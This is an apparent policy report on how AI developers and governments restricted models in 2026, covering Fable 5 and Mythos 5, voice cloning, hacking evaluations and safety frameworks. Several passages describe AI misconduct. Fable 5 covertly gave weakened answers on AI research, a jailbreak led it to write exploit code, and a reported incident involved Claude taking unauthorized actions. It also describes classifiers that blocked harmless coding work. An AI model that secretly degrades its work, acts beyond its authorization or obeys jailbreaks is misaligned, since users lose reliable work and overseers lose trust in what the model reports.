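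The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the disclosure "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics also worried that the limits would obstruct academic research, and many objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, however frustrating, but treated the hidden limits as the damaging part. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

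Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, also rejected the aim. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own best model for frontier development and give everyone else access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing while others caught up. Anthropic's stated fear, however, was that others might catch up without adequate safeguards. Because Anthropic's limit slowed everyone except Anthropic, it looked self-interested even to people who shared the company's worry.

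The 0.03% figure understates the harm from hiding the limit. It means 300 requests in a million, but anyone working on AI who got a poor answer would have had to wonder whether their request was one of them. A researcher whose training code failed might have concluded that her idea was wrong, when Fable had deliberately given her weakened advice. Tests of the model's ability at AI research would also have become unreliable. With a visible fallback, a researcher knows that a weaker model has answered and can take the question elsewhere.

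The best argument for secrecy is that a visible block shows a determined rival which request to rephrase. That is a reason to keep the detection method secret, but a company can do so and still tell users when it has weakened an answer, although this makes evasion somewhat easier. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing that the limits existed, since outsiders might otherwise have taken a long time to find them. But the disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page document, and users couldn't tell from it which of their answers to distrust.

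On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By 11 June it had revised the system card to say it would treat flagged requests like those that trigger its other classifiers, showing a notice to app users and giving a reason to businesses using the API. The company kept the restriction on AI development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a post on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help rivals even if its motives were partly commercial, but called the secrecy a serious mistake. Anthropic was able to drop the secrecy within days and keep the limit, which supports this view.

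OpenAI also began automatically redirecting some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Do and colleagues report that some users complained about interrupted conversations and about losing the model they preferred for emotional topics. OpenAI was trying to handle these conversations more safely, whereas Anthropic used Fable's hidden limit to deliberately give worse answers.

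Someone in distress may have chosen a model for its familiar manner, and may find a more careful reply from a different model less comforting, even if the switch was well meant. Do and colleagues included the rerouting among the five changes that came without adequate notice. Advance notice of when and why a switch might happen would have let users decide whether to have that conversation in ChatGPT.

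### Whether safeguards made Fable 5 possible

Developers can answer many of these complaints by pointing out that safeguards sometimes add usefulness by letting a company release a model it would otherwise withhold. Anthropic makes this argument about Fable's biology blocks. It says that blocking almost all biology at first let people outside biology use the model while the company refined its classifier, and that waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

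There is a strong argument that programmers lose little from a few mistaken fallbacks compared with what they gain from Fable. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, so it was credible that the company would not release such a model without new safeguards. It reported that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable had made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

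The US export controls in June also support the argument, because they made Fable unavailable to everyone until Anthropic added a new classifier. At least for hacking, then, Anthropic wasn't entirely free to choose between a restricted model and an unrestricted one.

Biologists gained much less from the early launch. They could use Fable for programming or writing, but on most biology questions they got Opus 4.8, which they already had. They lost little compared with no release, but they would have been better off if Fable had launched a few weeks later with a more precise classifier. Programmers would have been worse off with that delay. A figure such as "95% of sessions" averages the two groups together, so it doesn't show that launching early helped one and hurt the other.

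A developer can make almost any safeguard look like a gain by comparing it with not releasing the model, since the developer usually makes that decision too. The comparison is convincing only if the unrestricted model would have been too dangerous and a narrower safeguard wasn't ready. Anthropic has a reasonable case for its biology safeguard, because it judged that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and it took about two months to produce the narrower classifier. It has no such case for the hidden limits on AI development, because Fable stayed on the market after a visible fallback replaced them.

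## Whether competitors supply what was withheld

Undercutting happens when a competitor supplies what one developer has withheld, so that the restriction stops protecting people or costs the developer customers. Warnings about it usually combine three claims, which need different evidence:

- **A rival offers the capability.** The evidence is a test of the rival's product, including whether ordinary customers can use the capability or the rival blocks it too.
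- **The restricting developer loses users.** The evidence is figures on how many people left, where they went and why.
- **The developer then drops its restriction.** The evidence is a sequence of dates, plus some sign that the rival's product was the reason.

Each claim can be true without the others. Two students replicated GPT-2 in 2019, for example, but OpenAI had no GPT-2 customers to lose and continued its staged release as planned.

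### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes and edits pictures from written descriptions. People had to join a waiting list to use it, and OpenAI rejected uploaded photographs containing realistic faces, to prevent deceptive pictures of real people. On 22 August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, its own image generator. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it and switch off its safety filter. OpenAI began accepting uploaded faces on 19 September and ended the waiting list on 28 September.

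Both limits ended within six weeks of the rival's release, which fits the view that competition forced OpenAI to end them. OpenAI gave a different reason, telling users that it had improved its safety system and made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests. It also described harmless uses that the face ban had prevented, including helping a reconstructive surgeon's patients picture their results.

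OpenAI was probably going to end the waiting list anyway, because it had started inviting a million people from the list in July, a month before Stable Diffusion came out. Competition is a more plausible explanation for the end of the face ban, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing how much its safeguards had improved. But it kept blocking sexual images and likenesses of public figures, which Stable Diffusion could make. If OpenAI had only wanted to match its rival, it would have had the same reason to drop those limits.

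Competition can also weaken the safety argument for a restriction. Once people could alter faces with Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's ban on doing so with DALL-E prevented less harm, while surgeons and families lost as much as before. OpenAI could have lifted the ban without caring any less about safety. But the ban was probably still stopping some casual abusers when it ended, because DALL-E ran in a web browser and installing Stable Diffusion took some technical skill in its first weeks.

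### The first Claude

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. TIME later reported that the company had worried about setting off a race between developers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

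Anthropic said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. This is much more direct evidence than the dates in the DALL-E case, since Anthropic itself linked the release to competitors' products. It doesn't show that Anthropic gave up a principle under pressure, because if the aim was to avoid starting a race, ChatGPT had already removed most of the reason to wait.

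Anthropic may have lost the chance to become the company most people associated with chatbots when it held Claude back in 2022, though it had no Claude users to lose. Nobody can measure that loss, because it depends on how the public would have responded to a little-known company's chatbot several months before ChatGPT.

### Voice cloning

OpenAI has kept Voice Engine's copying feature from the general public since previewing it in 2024, while other companies have sold similar products. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, assessed six of them, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of the six. Those four had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed, and mostly relied on users to tick a box. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning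 without consent harder, for instance by asking for a recorded statement, though the researchers thought people could get around these checks.

Rivals supplied the voice cloning that OpenAI withheld, often with weak safeguards, but OpenAI kept its restriction. One possible reason is that voice cloning is a small part of OpenAI's business, so losing those customers costs it little. The same restriction would cost a company that sold only voice cloning much more.

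The restriction probably does little to stop a determined fraudster, who can sign up for one of the other products in minutes. It may prevent casual abuse, because hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT and most will never look for a specialised voice service.

### How quickly others matched Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within the month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The UK's AISI made the comparison using The Last Ones, a simulated company network. To finish the test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*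 found that Mythos Preview had improved most on earlier models in multi-step attacks, which makes this test relevant to the comparison.

| Model (2026) | Result on The Last Ones | Limits set by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; a later version finished 6 | Selected organisations only |
| GPT-5.5, April | Finished 2 of 10 attempts, later reported as 3 | Strict limits for the public, fewer for vetted defenders |
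| GLM-5.2, June | Reached step 11 on average | Open weights |
| Kimi K3, July | Finished 1 of 10 attempts; reached step 17 on average | Open weights; safeguards didn't prevent the test attacks |

Ten attempts are too few to tell whether a model that succeeded three times is better than one that succeeded twice. But GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks, so Anthropic's estimate was clearly too long. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first version. It had also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

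GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's ability, but OpenAI didn't make that ability available to everyone. A criminal who couldn't get Mythos Preview in April could therefore get the same help from OpenAI only by breaking its safeguards or passing its checks.

Open-weight models have no such checks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared just over three months after Mythos Preview. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, ran joint tests with AISI and found that the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. The gap was wider when the testers asked for working attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. The best models managed to run their own code on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Still, by July Kimi K3 was one of several models that could take over a small, poorly defended network. Four publicly released closed models had also done so, in tests with their makers' outer safeguards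 switched off.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the open-weight model that AISI found equal to Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot published its weights in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap is near the short end of Anthropic's estimate.

Moonshot had tried to limit this model's hacking ability by removing hacking-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning exercises, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. This restriction survives downloading better than a classifier does, because the weights themselves contain less of the skill. But the reduction was small compared with the general progress in Moonshot's models, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking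 than Kimi K3.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit depends on what other companies have built. If a closed developer builds a stronger hacking model and keeps it from the public, Moonshot could release the weights of a slightly weaker one without breaking its rule, even though the public would be getting that ability for the first time.

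The most capable models have also improved since June. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the hardest network AISI had built. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. Restrictions on the newest models therefore still withhold a capability that attackers can't get by downloading a model.

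### When the substitute is worse or harder to use

Withholding a feature can still prevent harm if the available substitute does less, demands more skill or takes longer to get working. A gap of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. These figures are rough because they come from fairly short tasks and the spring models beat the trend.

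An attacker can make up for some of that difference by trying again. If Kimi K3 finishes a simulated attack once in ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A model that finishes six times in ten needs only two attempts to reach 84%. A failed attempt has no consequences in the simulation, because the network has no active defenders and nobody responds to alarms. In a real company, nine noisy failures could alert defenders, so reliability matters more to a criminal than it does in the simulation.

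Open-weight models also cost much less to run. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. However, DeepSeek's model performed worse than the other two, and repeated attempts won't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

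A substitute for a withheld model can be harder to use, as the dispute over Mythos Preview's early discoveries shows. The security firm AISLE found that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when given the sections of code that contained them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, points out that AISLE's researchers already knew which sections to supply. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told her that the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving that an attack on it works. Mythos Preview had reportedly done both by itself.

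Someone could build a system that splits a large program into pieces and feeds each one to a small model. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought smaller models might match Mythos Preview this way, but only with more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools. A skilled criminal group can meet those requirements, but a teenager with a grudge mostly can't, so withholding the easier product may stop the teenager for months while barely slowing the group. This agrees with Commey's model, in which withholding gives the most protection against opportunistic attackers.

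### Whether restrictions drive users away

Companies rarely publish figures on why customers leave, so there is little evidence that restrictions have made developers lose users. In one case, Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to analyse a break-in. Character.AI went bankrupt within a year of banning open-ended chat for minors, but it was also fighting lawsuits from families and states, so its bankruptcy doesn't show how much the ban hurt the company.

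Investors reacted well to Anthropic's delay of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and kept climbing during the day. This is evidence against the view that markets always punish restraint.

But it's weak evidence about undercutting. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and rumours had spread over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so investors may have been reacting to something else. Share prices also reflect expected profits, and the delayed model had no customers yet. Anthropic might even have gained from the delay, since a visible but modest sacrifice could reassure employees and the public. In the preceding weeks, protesters had gathered outside its offices, prominent safety researchers had broken with it,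 and a coalition of campaigners had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

Rivals sometimes copy a restriction instead of exploiting it. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nolan reported that OpenAI was planning a phased release of its own security model to a small group of partners, and GPT-5.4-Cyber followed four days later. OpenAI's vetting scheme was older than Project Glasswing, though, so the company wasn't simply following Anthropic. Both companies risked having their models used in a serious attack, and officials were watching them closely. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Such pressure discourages a company from rushing to supply what its rival withheld, because doing so may upset the government.

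### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks account for competitors releasing models with weaker safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

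The clause is based on the common argument that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can easily switch to a competitor's product. The public announcement offers protection because outsiders can learn of a change and object to it.

On its own, the promise to stay more protective than the rival would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 20%. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 25% and still be more protective. If the rival publishes open weights with safeguards that anyone can remove, almost any safeguard would be enough. Only the condition about overall risk prevents a large cut, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

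OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, although open-weight models with weak safeguards became far better at hacking in 2026. OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with the right to relax its safeguards may not do so, particularly while its own model remains more dangerous than the substitutes.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

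Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had written that the original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

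Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

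In an appendix, Anthropic explains how it will respond to competitors. Its promises there cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
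| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost (for any model) | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no promise to delay if one careless competitor is close behind, the situation that people worried about a race fear most. A single developer with poor safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. The appendix also defines a highly capable model in terms of the speed of research, so a model could be extremely good at hacking without triggering either promise. Anthropic kept the appendix in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

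Anthropic did add some checks. It has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, the report has to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger other companies have created. That meets one of the main objections to marginal-risk arguments, that they can hide a high total risk.

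Critics cared more about the lost commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though thezvi preferred an open change to a silent breach later. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one participant recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. The employees had been more confident than the policy's wording justified. Since October 2024, it had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

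Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of a forecast. The change is often cited as proof that competition destroys safety commitments, but Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Acting in advance can be defended, since a company that waits until it is losing has every incentive to exaggerate the danger of pausing. A serious objection is that a commitment to pause is valuable mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before anyone could see whether it would hold.

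Events since February have only partly supported the forecast. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, restricted its hacking models in April, but Moonshot released open weights that nobody can monitor. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview and later delayed pretraining under the weaker policy, though no firm rule required it to.

### Calls for coordinated pacing

If companies want to slow down but each fears doing so alone, an agreement could help them all. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories didn't ask for an immediate pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of pacing automated AI research.

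Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he had come to believe that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Putting the agreement into practice was harder, according to an ABC News headline four days later (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

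When Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training over the summer, Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The pauses slowed both companies, but because they happened at about the same time, neither company fell far behind the other. The companies had not agreed to pause together, and each resumed most of the work after making its own repairs.

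Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Legality is a concern because competition law limits agreements between rivals to restrict what they sell, and verification is needed because a company can't see what is running in another's data centres. Reliable information about the others might be enough if every company would rather slow down together than race, but an agreement would also need penalties if some would rather keep going while the others wait.

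Anthropic's November delay tests whether one company can persuade others by going first. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Gangwar asked on 1 December whether any other company would follow. None appears to have announced a matching delay by 5 December, although five days is very little time to change a training schedule. A rival's decision would also be hard to interpret, because a company that had just finished a training run could announce a six-week wait with little disruption to its plans.

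## Who should decide, and by what criteria

In 2026, AI companies themselves made most of the decisions to restrict their products. In June, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Both actions bear on an old disagreement about whether developers, governments or independent evaluators should decide when a product is too dangerous to offer.

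### Developers, governments and evaluators

The case for letting developers decide is that they know their systems best and can act fastest. A developer can test a model before anyone else has it and adjust a classifier without waiting for a new rule. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, before previewing GPT-5.6 in June the company used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A developer may also have to pay if its product hurts someone, which gives it a reason to be careful.

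The main objection to letting developers decide is that their interests differ from the public's. Commey argues that a company may withhold more than is good for society, because restricting access can protect subscription income and keep users dependent, but may also release too much, because publishing a model's weights can help it set a technical standard or weaken a competitor's business while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Strong liability rules would reduce the temptation to release too much, but they are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed set of rules, found that the proposal treated liability for severe harm as a single principle and left out the details needed to make it work.

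Supporters of government control argue that voters can remove officials but not a company's board. A government can also bind careless developers along with careful ones, so no company has to hold back alone. Some developers also want the government to have this power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that days before the June order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed its risks were unacceptable.

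Officials could use such a power arbitrarily or for political ends, and Amodei asked for protection against both. A blog post, *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, warns that a government able to hold up releases could press companies to make their models describe the world the way it prefers. The post offers no evidence that this happened in June. Speed is a more ordinary problem. Toh and Jain describe thresholds set by law as authoritative but slow and coarse.

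Independent evaluators could combine technical skill with some distance from commercial and political pressure. Toh and Jain prefer this option, and want national AI safety institutes, and eventually an international standards body, to publish what evidence a system needs for each level of access. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argues that laws can't keep up with AI and that government should rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

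A developer that can choose among competing verifiers may choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private verification industry. But the government would need enough staff and tools at CAISI, its AI testing centre, to keep up with every release.

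These answers can be combined. According to ABC News, Amodei called in November for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could then block models whose safety hadn't kept pace with their capabilities. Evaluators would establish the facts and officials would make the decision, whereas in June officials made a decision without publishing the facts behind it.

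### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

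Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to send the models abroad or make them available to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick was concerned that the models might be used by military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

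Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable into something like a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

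The partner was Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

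If those results are right, the technique added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government doesn't appear to have published results of its own. The government could still argue that a bypass found within days of launch was a reason to look for bigger gaps, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities like those of Mythos 5. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5 itself, which only vetted defenders could use.

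Commerce eased the order in two steps, ending the controls after 18 days. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. In his second letter, Lutnick referred to "significant progress" but didn't explain what Anthropic had promised about future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

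The classifier that Anthropic added to stop the technique also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Since weaker models could do the same tasks, this block inconvenienced programmers while doing very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic also agreed to let the government test future models and their safeguards earlier, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. Earlier testing may protect people more than the classifier does, because officials can raise concerns before customers depend on a product.

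In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he cited CAISI as the body that assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler may have had other evidence, but without a published assessment nobody outside the government can tell why those safeguards were inadequate on 12 June.

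### The legal basis for the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without first making a public rule. The letter cited a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology and a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of that regulation odd, because Commerce used it to restrict every foreign national.

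A harder question is whether using a chatbot counts as exporting it. Fable users receive answers but not the model's weights or code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can acquire some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the relevant rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though skilled people can recover the source code from it.

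Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. He suggested that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. But the published letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the question may stay unresolved until the next order.

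### The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6

In late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

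The government appears to have relied on a request to OpenAI rather than a legal order. The framework from the June executive order wasn't ready, and it was meant to be voluntary anyway. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limit as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. However, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Lutnick called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. In July Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't cooperate. A company has little freedom to refuse a request when it has just seen a rival lose its two best products.

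On 7 July the administration approved a wider launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The approval followed further government testing, but officials hadn't publicly confirmed it, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

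OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users and defenders who needed them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that unexplained interventions would make companies slow to release new models. He wrote that every model has flaws that need repair, so developers would never know which one might lead to an order.

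The government was probably only partly responsible for the delay, because OpenAI had its own reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases, including a large increase in the model's abilities and uncertainty about how people might combine it with other tools. The request disrupted customers less than the order against Anthropic, since nobody lost a product they were already using. But it was harder to challenge. A company or customer can take a written order to court, whereas a private request may leave no decision for a judge to review.

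### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would replace such improvised decisions with a legal process, though none had become law by early December. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A revised version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Transformer describes two other proposals that would let the government block models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All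 three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

### How a capability threshold becomes a restriction

Developers already have rules for some of these decisions in their safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, finds that regulators increasingly agree on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks. The process usually has four steps:

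1. The developer names a severe danger, such as automated hacking, and describes the ability that would make it likely.
2. It tests whether the model has that ability.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards.
4. The developer judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and then releases the model, limits it or holds it back.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on where the threshold is set. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't build a complete working attack without help. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level for hacking, so the framework didn't require the kind of slowdown that GPT-6 Astra later faced.

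A threshold sets when a developer should act, but it doesn't settle how to release a model or who may use it. Commey argues that two equally capable models may need different release policies if attackers can easily find a substitute for only one of them. Toh and Jain complain that frameworks specify what developers must do as capability rises but give little guidance on which users may have that capability.

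Frameworks give even less guidance on ordinary features such as voice, images and companionship, partly because they are meant for larger harms. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm and Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic harm, while a cloned voice or a fake nude usually hurts one person at a time. No single use reaches either threshold, though the total harm can still be very large.

Another reason is that these features are often dangerous more because of the product than because of the model's abilities. Many programs can edit a photograph, but Grok posted its edits in public replies. Before launch, it is easier to test whether a model can write an exploit than whether a lonely teenager will sleep less after three months of talking to it. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with persuasion, which it removed from its framework in 2025.

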